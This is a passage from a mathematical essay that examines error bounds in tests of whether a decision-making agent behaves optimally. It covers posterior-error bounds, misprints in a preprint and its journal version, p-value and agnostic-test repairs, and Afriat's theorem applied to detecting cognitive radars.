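$$M_\lambda(t)=\frac{1}{(1+\lambda)^n}\Bigl(1+\frac{\lambda}{F(t)}\Bigr)^{nF_n(t)},$$

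where $n$ is the number of trials, $F_n$ the observed curve and $\lambda$ a positive number that the prover may choose. This quantity is large when the observed curve is too high. It is never negative, its average is 1 at every point, and as $t$ moves down the curve its expected next value always equals its present one. Doob's maximal inequality says that such a process ever reaches $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. That covers the whole curve in one step, with no need to add up a separate risk for each point.

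Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy then move from the curve to the probabilities of single actions. They assume that if every height is within $d$ of the truth, every $\hat p_m(a|x)$ is too, so the squared deviations in a cell with $A$ actions add up to at most $Ad^2$. This is correct for two actions but does not follow for three or more. The probability of an action in the middle of the list is the difference between two heights, so if one height is too large and the other too small, the error in that probability can be as much as $2d$. Allowing for this would divide the exponent in the final bound by four.

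### Dividing the allowance among the cells

The minimum perturbation $\varepsilon$ (whichever of $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ is positive) is an allowance for the whole record, to be divided among the cells. Let $u_{x,m}$ be the share of one cell. By the inequality above, the probability that the cell exceeds its share is at most $2\exp(-2K_{x,m}u_{x,m}/A)$. If no cell exceeds its share, the total deviation stays within $\varepsilon$. The union bound, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities, then gives

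$$P(\text{total deviation}>\varepsilon)\le\sum_{x,m}2\exp\Bigl(-\frac{2K_{x,m}u_{x,m}}{A}\Bigr),\qquad \sum_{x,m}u_{x,m}=\varepsilon .$$

This is true for any division of the allowance, so the observer may choose the one that makes the right side smallest. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy find it with a Lagrange multiplier. At the best division, shifting a tiny amount of allowance from one cell to another leaves the sum unchanged, so the derivative of each term must be the same. Solving for the shares gives

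$$u_{x,m}=\frac{A}{2K_{x,m}}\Bigl(\ln\frac{2K_{x,m}}{A}+\ln\lambda\Bigr),$$

where $\lambda$ is now the number that makes the shares add up to $\varepsilon$. Cells with few trials receive more of the allowance, as they should, since their counts are noisier. Putting the shares back into the sum produces the general bound. With $S=\sum_{x,m}1/K_{x,m}$,

$$\text{posterior error}\le A S\prod_{x,m}\Bigl(\frac{2K_{x,m}}{A}\Bigr)^{1/(K_{x,m}S)}\exp\Bigl(-\frac{2\varepsilon}{AS}\Bigr).$$

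Theorem 4 has the number of states $X$ where this formula has the number of actions $A$, which makes no difference when the two are equal. A more serious discrepancy is that the preprint's derivation gives an exponent of $-2\varepsilon/(XS)$, but the theorem has $-\varepsilon/S$. The two exponents agree when $X=2$. With four states and four actions, the printed exponent is twice the derived one, so an observer who relied on it would collect half as many trials as the derivation requires.

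When every cell has the same number of trials $K$, and there are as many actions as states, the bound simplifies to

$$2XM\exp\Bigl(-\frac{2K\varepsilon}{X^2M}\Bigr).$$

Each of the $XM$ cells has the same share of the allowance and the same chance of exceeding it. The factor in front includes each cell twice because its count can be too high or too low.

For the sorting program, with two states and two environments, the bound is $8e^{-K\varepsilon/4}$, where $K$ is the number of parts per cell. For the record with a gap of ten percentage points, $\varepsilon=0.02$, and the bound is 0.66 with 500 parts per cell, 0.054 with 1,000, and 0.0004 with 2,000. Below about 416 parts per cell, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative. Above that, it shrinks exponentially as $K$ increases.

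### Three environments in numbers

We can add a third line to the example, for car parts, with a stated loss of 4. The program must then be at least as accurate on car parts as on toys, and at least as accurate on aircraft parts as on car parts. With $X=2$ and $M=3$, the bound is $12e^{-K\varepsilon/6}$, which falls to 0.05 when $K\varepsilon=6\ln240$, or about 32.9. The table shows the corresponding distance $\sqrt\varepsilon$ from the opposite verdict and the gap in accuracy between two neighbouring lines that would produce it.

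| Trials per cell | Trials in all | $\varepsilon$ needed for a bound of 0.05 | Distance $\sqrt\varepsilon$ | Gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6,000 | 0.033 | 0.18 | 13 points |
| 10,000 | 60,000 | 0.0033 | 0.057 | 4.1 points |
| 100,000 | 600,000 | 0.00033 | 0.018 | 1.3 points |

Collecting a hundred times as many trials shortens the required distance tenfold. So 6,000 inspected parts can support a verdict about a program that is 13 points less accurate on aircraft parts than on car parts, but a difference of one or two points requires hundreds of thousands. No amount of data helps if the program is equally accurate on every line, because its true policy then lies on the boundary and any gap in the record is due to chance. The square of that gap typically shrinks in proportion to $1/K$, and so does $\varepsilon$, so $K\varepsilon$ does not grow as trials are added.

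### Uneven records and the sample-size condition

Faulty parts are usually rarer than sound ones, and faulty aircraft parts may be rarer still. In the case of two lines, if the cell for faulty aircraft parts holds only 100 trials and the other three cells hold 1,000 each, the general formula gives a bound of 0.95 with $\varepsilon=0.02$ as before, compared with 0.054 when all four cells hold 1,000. The small cell accounts for more than three quarters of the bound, even though it takes half of the allowance. Spreading the same 3,100 parts evenly across the cells would give a bound of 0.17, so an observer who can choose which parts to inspect benefits from filling the emptiest cell first.

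A record can be so uneven that the formula for the shares breaks down. If one cell has far fewer trials than the others and $\varepsilon$ is small, the formula assigns the small cell a negative share, which makes no sense. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy exclude such records with a sample-size condition. In the notation used here, it reads

$$\varepsilon\ge\sum_{x,m}\frac{A}{2K_{x,m}}\Bigl(\ln\frac{2K_{x,m}}{A}-\min_{x',m'}\ln\frac{2K_{x',m'}}{A}\Bigr),$$

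which is exactly the requirement that the smallest cell's share not be negative. For the uneven record above, the right side is 0.007, so a minimum perturbation of 0.02 satisfies the condition.

The "sample-size condition" also depends on how evenly the trials are spread across cells, so its name is a little misleading. If all cells hold the same number of trials, every bracket is zero and the condition holds even with ten trials per cell. For uneven records, the right side shrinks as all the counts grow together, so enough data will satisfy the condition for any positive $\varepsilon$. In the simulation with 100 environments and four hypotheses, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy found that the condition held once each environment had more than roughly 1,000 samples.

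Meeting the condition makes the formula valid but doesn't guarantee a small bound. In that simulation, a thousand samples per environment would give about 250 for each of the 400 cells. With equal cells, the general bound is then $800e^{-0.31\varepsilon}$, which falls to 0.05 only when $\varepsilon$ reaches about 31. The record would then have to differ from the nearest record with the opposite verdict by about 0.28 in a typical cell. With the 10 million trials per environment that the simulation used, the required $\varepsilon$ drops to 0.003.

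### When the observer also records stopping times

In sequential hypothesis testing, the observer uses the average stopping time as well as the action policy, and this average is also subject to chance. Theorem 5 of the preprint adds the squared changes in the average stopping times to both minimum perturbations. To control the new source of error it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of independent quantities that lie within known limits. If no trial can last longer than $\tau_{\max}$ observations, then the average over the $K_m$ trials in environment $m$ satisfies

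$$P(|\hat C_m-C_m|>\eta)\le2\exp\Bigl(-\frac{2K_m\eta^2}{\tau_{\max}^2}\Bigr).$$

This has the same form as the bound for a cell, so each environment's stopping time simply becomes one more claimant on the allowance, and the same calculation goes through. The quantity $AS$ in the general bound is replaced by

$$R=A\sum_{x,m}\frac1{K_{x,m}}+\tau_{\max}^2\sum_m\frac1{K_m},$$

and the exponent is $-2\varepsilon/R$. (Here the preprint prints the exponent that its derivation supports. Deleting the stopping-time terms from Theorem 5 gives $-2\varepsilon/(XS)$, which is further evidence that the exponent in Theorem 4 is a misprint.)

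Because $\tau_{\max}$ is squared, using the extra information can require many more trials. The earlier program uses more photographs for aircraft parts than for toys (five against four) but is less accurate on them (80% against 90%), which no positive error costs can justify. The smallest change that would let the record pass is to shift the accuracies until they are very slightly higher for aircraft parts, so $\varepsilon_1$ is again 0.02. Making the stopping times equal instead would be a larger change, of 0.5. If the program never takes more than ten photographs, the stopping times contribute 100 of the 108 parts of $R$. The observer then needs about 12,700 trials per cell for a bound of 0.05, compared with about 1,000 for the test of the stated costs without stopping times.

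Theorem 5 also assumes that the observer knows $\tau_{\max}$, the maximum stopping time. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy justify using Hoeffding's inequality by noting that the stopping time is finite with probability one, but this does not guarantee that it has a maximum. A fair coin will eventually come up heads with probability one, but no fixed number of tosses is certain to produce a head. Similarly, an agent that stops when its belief crosses a threshold can receive conflicting evidence for any length of time, and with the normally distributed observations in their simulations, the stopping time has no maximum. The theorem therefore requires an agent with a deadline. However, a deadline generally changes the best strategy, because the thresholds should then depend on how much time is left, while the test for this special case assumes fixed thresholds.

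### Search and the slower bound

In the search problem, the number of looks at a location has no upper limit either, since an agent may miss the target any number of times. Theorem 6 therefore uses Chebyshev's inequality, which requires only a variance. It states that the probability that an average differs from its true value by more than $d$ is at most the variance of that average divided by $d^2$.

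To obtain the variance, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy restrict the problem until the best search becomes very regular. The target is equally likely to be in any location, and a look in the right place succeeds with the same probability everywhere. The observer doesn't know this probability but knows that it is at least some number $\rho$. It must also be high enough, relative to the spread of the search costs, that after one unsuccessful look at a location every other location is at least as attractive. An optimal agent then visits each location once in a fixed order and repeats the cycle until it finds the target. The number of cycles follows a geometric distribution, like the number of coin tosses before the first head, and the variance of its average over $K$ trials is at most $(1-\rho)/(\rho^2K)$. Dividing the allowance among the cells as before gives

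$$\text{posterior error}\le\frac{(1-\rho)A}{\rho^2\varepsilon}\Bigl(\sum_{x,m}K_{x,m}^{-1/2}\Bigr)^2 .$$

With equal cells, this bound falls in proportion to $1/K$, much more slowly than an exponential. For three locations, three environments and $\rho=0.6$, the bound is $270/(K\varepsilon)$, so $K\varepsilon$ must reach 5,400 for a bound of 0.05 and 54,000 for 0.005. In the general theorem with the same number of cells and three actions, the corresponding figures are about 79 and 111. (The two values of $\varepsilon$ have different units, since one measures looks and the other probabilities, but the rates of improvement can still be compared.) Reducing the bound tenfold therefore takes ten times as much data for search, but only about 40% more for general stopping. The slow rate comes from Chebyshev's inequality rather than the search problem. Long runs of luck under a geometric distribution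 are exponentially rare, so a sharper inequality could restore an exponential bound.

The restrictions matter more than the rate. The paper's own search simulation does not satisfy them. Its three locations have different detection probabilities (0.7, 0.68 and 0.6), and in one environment the costs of a look range from 1 to 4, which would require a detection probability of at least 0.75. The regular cycle also holds only for optimal agents. A non-optimal agent may look in any order, and its counts may vary much more. The derivation therefore does not support the bound on false acceptances, where the agent is non-optimal by definition.

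### The journal version

The 2023 journal article proves the same three results with some changes.

| | Preprint | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| General stopping problem | Theorem 4 | Theorem 11 |
| Sequential hypothesis testing | Theorem 5 | Theorem 13 |
| Search | Theorem 6 | Theorem 15 |
| Meaning of "Type-I error" | Probability of failing, given an optimal agent | Probability of an optimal agent, given a failure |
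| Prior probability of optimality | One half | Not specified |
| Count that appears in the constants | States | Actions |

The journal version corrects the preprint by replacing the number of states with the number of actions, because the deviations within a cell add up over actions. It also writes the general exponent as $-K_H\varepsilon$, where $K_H=1/S$ is the harmonic mean of the cell counts, divided by the number of cells. An uneven record lowers $K_H$ and so loosens the bound. For four cells of 1,000 trials each, $K_H$ is 250, but it falls to 77 if one of them holds only 100. The exponent still lacks the factor of $2/A$, so it is right only for two actions.

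The journal version introduces two misprints that could mislead anyone who programs the formulas directly. In the theorem on sequential hypothesis testing, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy define the effective sample size as the sum $R$, but the exponent needs the reciprocal of $R$. As written, the exponential factor would approach 1 instead of zero as the record grew. The sample-size condition also requires both $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ to exceed the threshold, which is impossible for an uneven record because one of them is always zero. The preprint correctly requires this only of the larger of the two. However, the journal version corrects an omission in the preprint by adding the condition to the assumptions of Theorem 4, whose proof relies on it.

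The change of terms affects how to read the results, because the journal version uses "Type-I error probability" to mean a posterior error. A posterior error depends on the prior probability of optimality, which the journal version no longer specifies. It can also be several times the false rejection rate, as in the earlier example of 1,000 agents.

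## What the bounds guarantee and where they fail

The bound in Theorem 4 changes from one record to the next, because the observer computes the minimum perturbation from the record itself. An error rate, however, is a fixed number determined by the test, the sample size and the agent (or population of agents) before anyone collects data. Most of the theorem's difficulties arise because it equates the two.

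### One error rate, many bounds

Suppose three observers each record 1,000 parts per cell from the same sorting program and test it against the stated losses of 2 and 6. The first finds it 8 percentage points less accurate on aircraft parts than on toys, which gives a bound of 0.33. The second finds a gap of 10 points, which gives 0.054, and the third finds 12 points, which gives 0.006. According to the theorem, all three are upper limits on the same quantity, the probability that an agent is optimal given that it failed the test. If all three were valid, only the lowest would matter, and a fourth observer with a more extreme record could lower it further. Read literally, the theorem therefore makes the error probability practically zero for every program.

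The slip occurs near the end of the proof. The inequality for sampling deviations holds for any distance fixed in advance, but Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy set that distance equal to the $\varepsilon_1$ or $\varepsilon_2$ of the observed record. The journal version does the same.

The bounds also fail if each is read as applying only to the record that produced it. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality limits the probability of a deviant record given a policy, but the theorem is about the probability of a policy given a record. That probability depends on how common each policy was to begin with, which an even prior between "optimal" and "not optimal" does not specify.

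Suppose half the programs in a population are 85% accurate on both lines, and so optimal, while the other half are 0.01 percentage points less accurate on aircraft parts. With 2,000 parts per cell, a record of 90% on toys and 80% on aircraft parts has a bound of 0.0004. But the two kinds of program are almost equally likely to produce such a record, so by Bayes' rule the probability that this program is optimal is still 46%. Such records would be very rare in this population, and the inequality limits only how often they occur.

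### The conversion and the count of actions

The preprint pairs posterior errors with the wrong ordinary error rates because Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy swap the formulas for $P(H_1\mid\text{pass})$ and $P(H_0\mid\text{fail})$ in the appendix. For example, a failing record has $\varepsilon_2 = 0$, so with two lines and equal cells the bound on the posterior Type-II error is 8. The preprint's bound on the false rejection rate is then $8/(1-8)$, which is negative. In the correct pairing, the false rejection rate is paired with $\varepsilon_1$.

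The journal version omits the conversion, which also removes the mistake. In their closing discussion, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy still list bounds on both kinds of error among the results, but the theorems now cover only the posterior kind.

When an agent has three or more actions, both versions also use too small a bound on the deviations of single actions. If the cumulative curve is within $d$ of the truth, the sum of squared deviations in a cell can reach $(4A-6)d^2$, but the proof bounds it by $Ad^2$.

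The obvious repair is to replace $A$ with $4A-6$ in the bound, which weakens the exponent. Another repair avoids the cumulative curve by applying Hoeffding's inequality to each action separately. Adding up the risks for $A$ actions multiplies the bound by $A$ but does not change the exponent. With four states, four actions and two environments, the original argument needs $K\varepsilon$ to reach about 92 for a bound of 0.05. The first repair raises this to 231 and the second to 114.

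### An optimal program that fails half the time

Even with the algebra corrected, the theorem does not hold for the plain feasibility detector, the test that accepts whenever the inequalities have a solution. A program that is 85% accurate on both lines is optimal under the stated losses, since exchanging its strategies changes nothing. Its record passes only if the measured accuracy on aircraft parts is at least as high as on toys, and for this program chance alone decides which is higher. With 1,000 parts per cell, it fails 49% of the time, slightly less than half because ties count as passes. With a million parts per cell, it fails almost exactly half the time.

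More environments make this worse. With toys, car parts and aircraft parts, the three measured accuracies must come out in the right order. If a program is equally accurate on all three, the six possible orders are equally likely, so it fails about 83% of the time. With five environments it fails more than 99% of the time, although it is optimal throughout.

No bound below one half on the false rejection rate can hold for all optimal agents, whatever the sample size. The same is true of the false acceptance rate with two lines, because a program that is very slightly worse on aircraft parts passes the test nearly half the time.

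### The same number as a p-value

The bound becomes valid if the observer interprets it differently. Let $D$ be the true sampling deviation, the sum of squared differences between the empirical policy and the agent's real one. Let $B(t)$ be the upper bound on the probability that $D$ is at least $t$, which is $8e^{-Kt/4}$ for the sorting program with equal cells. $B(t)$ decreases as $t$ grows.

If the agent is optimal, its real policy is one of the policies that pass. Since $\varepsilon_1$ is the squared distance from the record to the nearest of these, it cannot exceed $D$. It follows that $B(\varepsilon_1)\ge B(D)$, and $B(\varepsilon_1)$ can fall to $\alpha$ only if the sampling deviation is at least as large as the distance $t_\alpha$ at which $B(t_\alpha)=\alpha$:

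$$P\bigl(B(\varepsilon_1)\le\alpha \mid \text{optimal}\bigr)\le P(D\ge t_\alpha)\le\alpha .$$

The distance $t_\alpha$ depends only on the sample size and the significance level, so the observer can fix it before collecting data. $B(\varepsilon_1)$ is therefore a valid p-value for the null hypothesis that the agent is optimal. The argument requires no prior or conversion, and it holds for every optimal agent, including the program that is equally accurate on both lines.

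The argument also works with the null hypothesis reversed. If the agent is not optimal, its real policy is one of those that fail, so $\varepsilon_2$ cannot exceed $D$. This makes $B(\varepsilon_2)$ a valid p-value for the null hypothesis that the agent is *not* optimal. Economists sometimes reverse the null hypothesis in this way when they test whether shoppers are optimising.

For a gap of ten points and 2,000 parts per cell, the number is still 0.0004, but it now means that an optimal program would produce a record this far from passing at most four times in 10,000. The probability that this program is optimal still depends on the observer's prior.

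The repair extends to sequential hypothesis testing if the agent has a deadline that the observer knows. For search, the limit on sampling deviations assumes the regular search cycle of an optimal agent, so the repair gives a p-value for "optimal" but none for "not optimal". The observer can therefore reject the hypothesis that a searcher is optimal but cannot certify that it is. Even a rejection may only mean that the extra assumptions were wrong, for instance because the target was easier to spot in some places than in others.

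### Rejected, certified or undecided

With two p-values, the observer *rejects* the program if $B(\varepsilon_1)$ is at most $\alpha$, *certifies* it if $B(\varepsilon_2)$ is at most $\beta$, and leaves it *undecided* otherwise. The observer cannot both reject and certify a program, since at most one of the perturbations is positive. This test rejects any optimal agent with probability at most $\alpha$ and certifies any non-optimal agent with probability at most $\beta$.

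With 1,000 parts per cell and a 5% limit on each error rate, the test rejects the sorting program if its measured accuracy is at least 10.1 percentage points lower on aircraft parts than on toys. It certifies the program if its accuracy is at least 10.1 points higher on aircraft parts. With 10,000 parts per cell, both thresholds are 3.2 points.

Statisticians call such procedures agnostic tests. *Agnostic tests can control the type I and type II errors simultaneously* (Coscrato, Izbicki and Stern, 2018) traces the idea to a short 1976 passage by Jerzy Neyman, which allows a test to accept, reject or remain in doubt. Remaining in doubt counts as a third kind of error, but a milder one because, as *Interpretable hypothesis tests* (2019) points out, the observer always knows when it has happened.

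Coscrato and colleagues also show how to build an agnostic test from a single ordinary p-value, rejecting if it is below $\alpha$ and accepting if it is at least $1-\beta$. This shortcut requires, among other things, that the underlying tests be at least as likely to reject when the null hypothesis is false as when it is true. Using $B(\varepsilon_1)$ as the p-value would lead to wrong acceptances, because $B(\varepsilon_1)$ is only an upper limit on a p-value and is often far too large. For example, a program that fails by one point on 1,000 parts per cell has $B(\varepsilon_1)=7.6$, and the shortcut would accept it. Acceptance therefore needs a separate calculation with $\varepsilon_2$.

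Controlling both errors is most restrictive on the border of the null hypothesis. Coscrato and colleagues find that, in the standard models they study, the probability of accepting a true null hypothesis on its border is at most the smaller of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A program with exactly equal accuracies is optimal, but a test that limits each error to 5% certifies it at most 5% of the time. Coscrato and colleagues also describe a test that ignores the data and randomly rejects with probability $\alpha$ or accepts with probability $\beta$. On the border, the best test is no more likely to accept than this random one.

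If the stated costs, including the price of a photograph, leave only one optimal policy, an arbitrarily small change can make any passing record fail. $\varepsilon_2$ is then always zero, so certification is impossible. To certify such a program, an observer has to test a looser claim, for example that its expected cost is within 2% of the minimum.

At the opposite extreme, the costs are left free and every policy passes. No failing record exists to measure a distance to, so $\varepsilon_2$ is infinite and the p-value for "not optimal" is zero. The test therefore certifies every program after a few trials. It makes no errors, because no program is non-optimal under free costs, but for the same reason the certificate gives no useful information about the program.

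After an undecided verdict, the observer may collect more data and test again. Each new test is another chance of a wrong verdict, so the 5% error allowance has to cover all the tests together. The observer could allow 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second, and so on. For a record with a ten-point gap, each halving adds only about 139 parts per cell to the number the general bound requires.

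If undecided programs stay in use as certified ones do, the effective false acceptance rate is the probability that the test fails to reject a program it should reject. The 5% limit on false certificates does not cap this probability.

### Distance from the boundary

The observer has to specify how far a non-optimal agent is from optimal before saying how often the test misses it. Let $r$ be the distance from the agent's real policy to the nearest policy that passes. With unlimited data, $\varepsilon_1$ would equal $r^2$. For the sorting program, $r^2=2\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the true shortfall in accuracy on aircraft parts.

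The plain detector can pass this agent only if the record differs from the real policy by at least $r$, which happens with probability at most $B(r^2)$. This bound is the theorem's formula with the true distance in place of the measured one, and with that change it does limit an error rate. The same formula bounds the probability of rejecting an optimal agent whose policy is at least $r$ inside the passing set.

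The other two cases follow from the triangle inequality. The test avoids rejection only if the record is within $\sqrt{t_\alpha}$ of the passing set, and it issues a certificate only if the record is at least $\sqrt{t_\beta}$ inside that set. The table gives the results for a program with a true shortfall of ten points and 4,060 parts per cell, with $\alpha=\beta=5\%$.

| Event | How far the record must stray | Limit on its probability | Value |
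|---|---|---|---|
| The plain detector passes the program | $r$ | $B(r^2)$ | 0.00000001 |
| The 5% test fails to reject it | $r-\sqrt{t_\alpha}$ | $B\bigl((r-\sqrt{t_\alpha})^2\bigr)$ | 0.05 |
| The 5% test certifies it | $r+\sqrt{t_\beta}$ | $B\bigl((r+\sqrt{t_\beta})^2\bigr)$ | below $10^{-18}$ |

The plain detector catches this program far more often than the 5% test does, but it does so by also rejecting many optimal programs, including half of those with equal accuracies.

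As $r$ shrinks to zero, the first two limits become useless, and no other test could avoid this. For example, a program that is 85% accurate on both toys and aircraft parts is optimal, while one that is 85.05% accurate on toys and 84.95% accurate on aircraft parts is not. With 1,000 parts per cell, any test's probability of rejecting differs between the two programs by less than 4.5 percentage points. A test that rejects the first program at most 5% of the time must therefore fail to reject the second more than 90% of the time. More data would separate these two programs, but for any amount of data there is another pair too close to tell apart.

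For this reason a false acceptance rate is meaningful only for a stated separation from the boundary. An observer who wants to limit false acceptances to 5% has to choose the smallest shortfall worth detecting, perhaps three points, and collect enough data to detect it. The test will often accept programs with smaller shortfalls. The harm is limited in this example because a program's mistake in assigning its strategies raises its total stopping cost in proportion to the shortfall. With losses of 2 and 6, exchanging the strategies of a program with a shortfall of $\delta$ would save $4\delta$, which is 0.4 for ten points and 0.004 for a tenth of a point.

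### The price of generality

The program with a measured accuracy of 90% on toys and 80% on aircraft parts has a minimum perturbation of 0.02. For this value, $8e^{-0.02K/4}$ falls to 0.05 when $K$ is about 1,015, which means 2,030 parts in each environment, half sound and half faulty.

An ordinary test comparing two proportions gives the same result with $n=68$ parts per environment, whereas the general bound requires about 30 times as many. The test divides the difference in accuracy, 0.1, by its standard error, $\sqrt{(0.9\times0.1+0.8\times0.2)/n}$, and rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level if the result exceeds 1.645.

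Part of the excess arises because the bound limits the combined error in all four cells, in every direction, when all that matters here is whether the measured accuracy on toys is too high relative to that on aircraft parts. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference in accuracy reduces the requirement to 300 parts per environment, about a seventh of what the bound requires. This test is still valid for every sample size and every pair of accuracies. The remaining factor of 4.4 arises because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable program possible, while the ordinary comparison estimates the variability from the record and relies on a large-sample approximation.

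These figures are for a record that happens to show a gap of exactly ten points. A program whose *true* shortfall is ten points will show a smaller gap about half the time, so an observer who wants to be fairly sure of rejecting it needs more data:

| Parts per environment for a test at the 5% level | General bound | Hoeffding on the difference | Ordinary comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| To reject when the record shows a ten-point gap | 2,030 | 300 | 68 |
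| For 80% power against a true ten-point shortfall | 2,430 | 463 | 155 |
| For 95% power against a true ten-point shortfall | 2,840 | 652 | 271 |

At 95% power, the general bound is about ten times as demanding as the ordinary comparison. (The powers in the table use the normal approximation. The general bound can itself guarantee 95% power only with 8,120 parts per environment.)

The general bound is so conservative that the test's actual false-rejection rate is far below the nominal 5%. With 2,030 parts per environment, the test rejects an optimal program fewer than two times in a billion. This may be acceptable to an observer who mainly wants to avoid false rejections. But an undecided verdict is very weak evidence that the program is sound, because the test had little chance of detecting anything but a gross fault.

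### Simulated thresholds

The ordinary comparison works because two lines with stated losses leave a single inequality to test. Many environments produce many inequalities, so the observer needs a threshold for the distance $\varepsilon_1$ that is less conservative than $t_\alpha$. Economists have worked on the same problem. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2016) tests whether the choices of a population of shoppers could come from people who each maximise some utility, with tastes that may differ. Its test statistic is the sample size times the squared distance from the observed choice frequencies to the nearest frequencies that such a population could produce. Apart from optional weights, this is $\varepsilon_1$ multiplied by the number of observations.

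The threshold comes from a bootstrap, which draws many artificial records from the observed one to estimate how much records vary by chance. The artificial records must come from a population that satisfies the null hypothesis, so the procedure first moves the observed frequencies to the nearest admissible point. That alone is not enough, because the statistic's behaviour changes abruptly between an inequality that holds strictly and one that holds with equality, and the observer cannot tell from a finite record which is the case. For a sorting program with equal accuracies, $\varepsilon_1$ is positive in half of all records, however long, but if the program is even slightly better on aircraft parts, $\varepsilon_1$ is zero in almost every sufficiently long record.

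The remedy is to shrink the admissible set slightly before simulating, so that any inequality the record satisfies only narrowly holds with equality in the simulated population. The amount of shrinkage is set by $\sqrt{\ln N/N}$, where $N$ is the smallest number of observations at any one set of prices. The shrinkage goes to zero as data accumulate, but more slowly than the sampling error. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (2024) uses the same statistic and the same kind of shrinkage.

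The shoppers' problem needs this detour because nobody can write out its inequalities in practice. The admissible set is a mixture of consistent types of shopper, and the largest case in the 2016 paper's empirical application has 336,467 types. The observer of the sorting program can write out the inequalities, because for stated costs NIAS and NIAC are an explicit, finite list of linear inequalities in the action policy. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* mentions a simpler method for such lists, generalised moment selection, which sets aside the inequalities that the record satisfies by a wide margin and treats the rest as equalities. If only one inequality is close to binding, the threshold is essentially the same as in the ordinary comparison.

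Simulated thresholds have a weaker guarantee than the general bound. They keep the false rejection rate near 5% once the record is long enough, but the theory doesn't give a minimum length. For a cell with only a few dozen faulty aircraft parts, the observer may prefer a Hoeffding bound on the difference in question, which requires more data but holds at any sample size.

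## Tests when the actions are measured with noise

The bounds so far deal with sampling error, where the observer records every action correctly but records too few of them. Measurement error is a different problem, which arises when the agent chooses a quantity, such as how much to buy or how long to point a sensor at a target. One accurately measured choice per environment can then be enough to show that an agent is not optimising, but an imprecise measurement can make an optimal agent appear suboptimal.

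### Afriat's theorem

Suppose the sorting program also decides how many hours to run its cameras on each line, and the price of an hour varies by line and by day. On day $t$ the prices are $\alpha_t$, and the program buys the hours $\beta_t$ and spends $\alpha_t\cdot\beta_t$. The program is a utility maximiser if its purchase each day has the highest utility of all those that cost no more. The utility must be monotone, which here means that more hours on either line are always better.

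Afriat's theorem states that three conditions on a finite record are equivalent:

- Some monotone utility function explains every purchase.
- There are numbers $u_t$ and $\lambda_t>0$ such that $u_s-u_t\le\lambda_t\,\alpha_t\cdot(\beta_s-\beta_t)$ for every pair of days $s$ and $t$.
- The revealed preferences contain no strict cycle.

In the inequalities, $u_t$ is the utility of day $t$'s purchase and $\lambda_t$ is the utility of a little more money on that day. If the inequalities have a solution, the observer can write down a utility that explains the record:

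$$U(\beta)=\min_t\{u_t+\lambda_t\,\alpha_t\cdot(\beta-\beta_t)\}.$$

This function assigns utility $u_t$ to $\beta_t$ and at most $u_t$ to anything else within the program's budget on day $t$. It is also concave, meaning that extra hours never become more valuable as the program buys more. Krishnamurthy notes that no finite record can therefore show that a utility maximiser's utility is not concave.

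The third condition uses preferences inferred from what the agent turned down. If $\beta_s$ would have cost no more than $\beta_t$ on day $t$, then buying $\beta_t$ shows that the agent likes $\beta_t$ at least as much as $\beta_s$. If $\beta_s$ would have cost less, the preference is strict, because the agent could have bought $\beta_s$ and a little extra. A strict cycle is a chain of these preferences that leads back to its starting point and includes at least one strict preference.

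For example, suppose an hour costs 1 on the toy line and 2 on the aircraft line on the first day, and the program buys one hour for toys and two for aircraft parts. On the second day the prices are reversed, and it buys two hours for toys and one for aircraft parts. It spends 5 each day, but the other day's purchase would have cost only 4. The program would therefore have to strictly prefer each purchase to the other, which is impossible. The inequalities become $u_2-u_1\le-\lambda_1$ and $u_1-u_2\le-\lambda_2$, which add up to $0\le-(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)$, and no positive $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ satisfy this.

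NIAC also rules out cycles, but it adds up the savings around each one, because costs have the same units in every environment. Afriat's $\lambda_t$ allows the value of money to change from day to day, so the size of a saving does not affect the exact test, though it matters a great deal once there is measurement error.

### Are the violations larger than the noise?

Hal Varian proposed a statistical version in a 1985 article on optimising behaviour with measurement error. His method finds the smallest total squared change in the measured quantities that would remove every violation. If the agent is optimal, this minimum cannot exceed the sum of the squared measurement errors, just as $\varepsilon_1$ cannot exceed the sampling deviation in the sampling problem. For independent normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, that sum divided by $\sigma^2$ has a chi-squared distribution, which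 gives the threshold.

In the camera example, the smallest total squared change is 0.1. With four measured quantities, the 5% threshold is 9.49, so Varian's test rejects if $\sigma$ is below 0.103 hours, or about six minutes. An observer who does not know $\sigma$ can instead ask, as Varian suggested, whether errors of six minutes are plausible.

Fleissig and Whitney (2005), in *Testing for the Significance of Violations of Afriat's Inequalities*, and Jones and Edgerton (2009) developed further tests for noisy data. Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues (2020) drew on both in *Identifying Cognitive Radars* to build a detector for cognitive radars, which adapt their behaviour to the targets they track.

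### The radar detector

The observer controls several drones, and a hostile radar divides its time among them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues treat the fraction of time the radar gives each drone as a purchase. Its price measures how precisely the radar can already predict that drone's position, which the observer can change by manoeuvring the drone. The hypothesis is that the radar maximises some utility subject to a limit on its total spending. Receivers on the drones measure the fractions with errors $\epsilon_t$, so the observer sees $\bar\beta_t=\beta_t+\epsilon_t$ instead of the true fractions $\beta_t$.

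The test statistic $\Phi^*$ is the smallest relaxation that lets the noisy record pass. It is the smallest $\Phi\ge0$ for which some $u_t$ and $\lambda_t>0$ satisfy

$$u_s-u_t\le\lambda_t\bigl[\alpha_t\cdot(\bar\beta_s-\bar\beta_t)+\Phi\bigr]\quad\text{for all } s,t.$$

The product $\lambda_t\Phi$ makes the problem non-convex, but for any fixed $\Phi$ the inequalities are linear. The observer can therefore search over values of $\Phi$ for the smallest that makes them feasible. In the camera example $\Phi^*$ is 1, the amount that the program could have saved each day. In a longer record, a cycle disappears once the relaxation exceeds the smallest saving in it, so the cycle whose smallest saving is largest determines $\Phi^*$.

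To decide whether $\Phi^*$ is too large, the observer compares it with the largest effect that noise could have on any one comparison:

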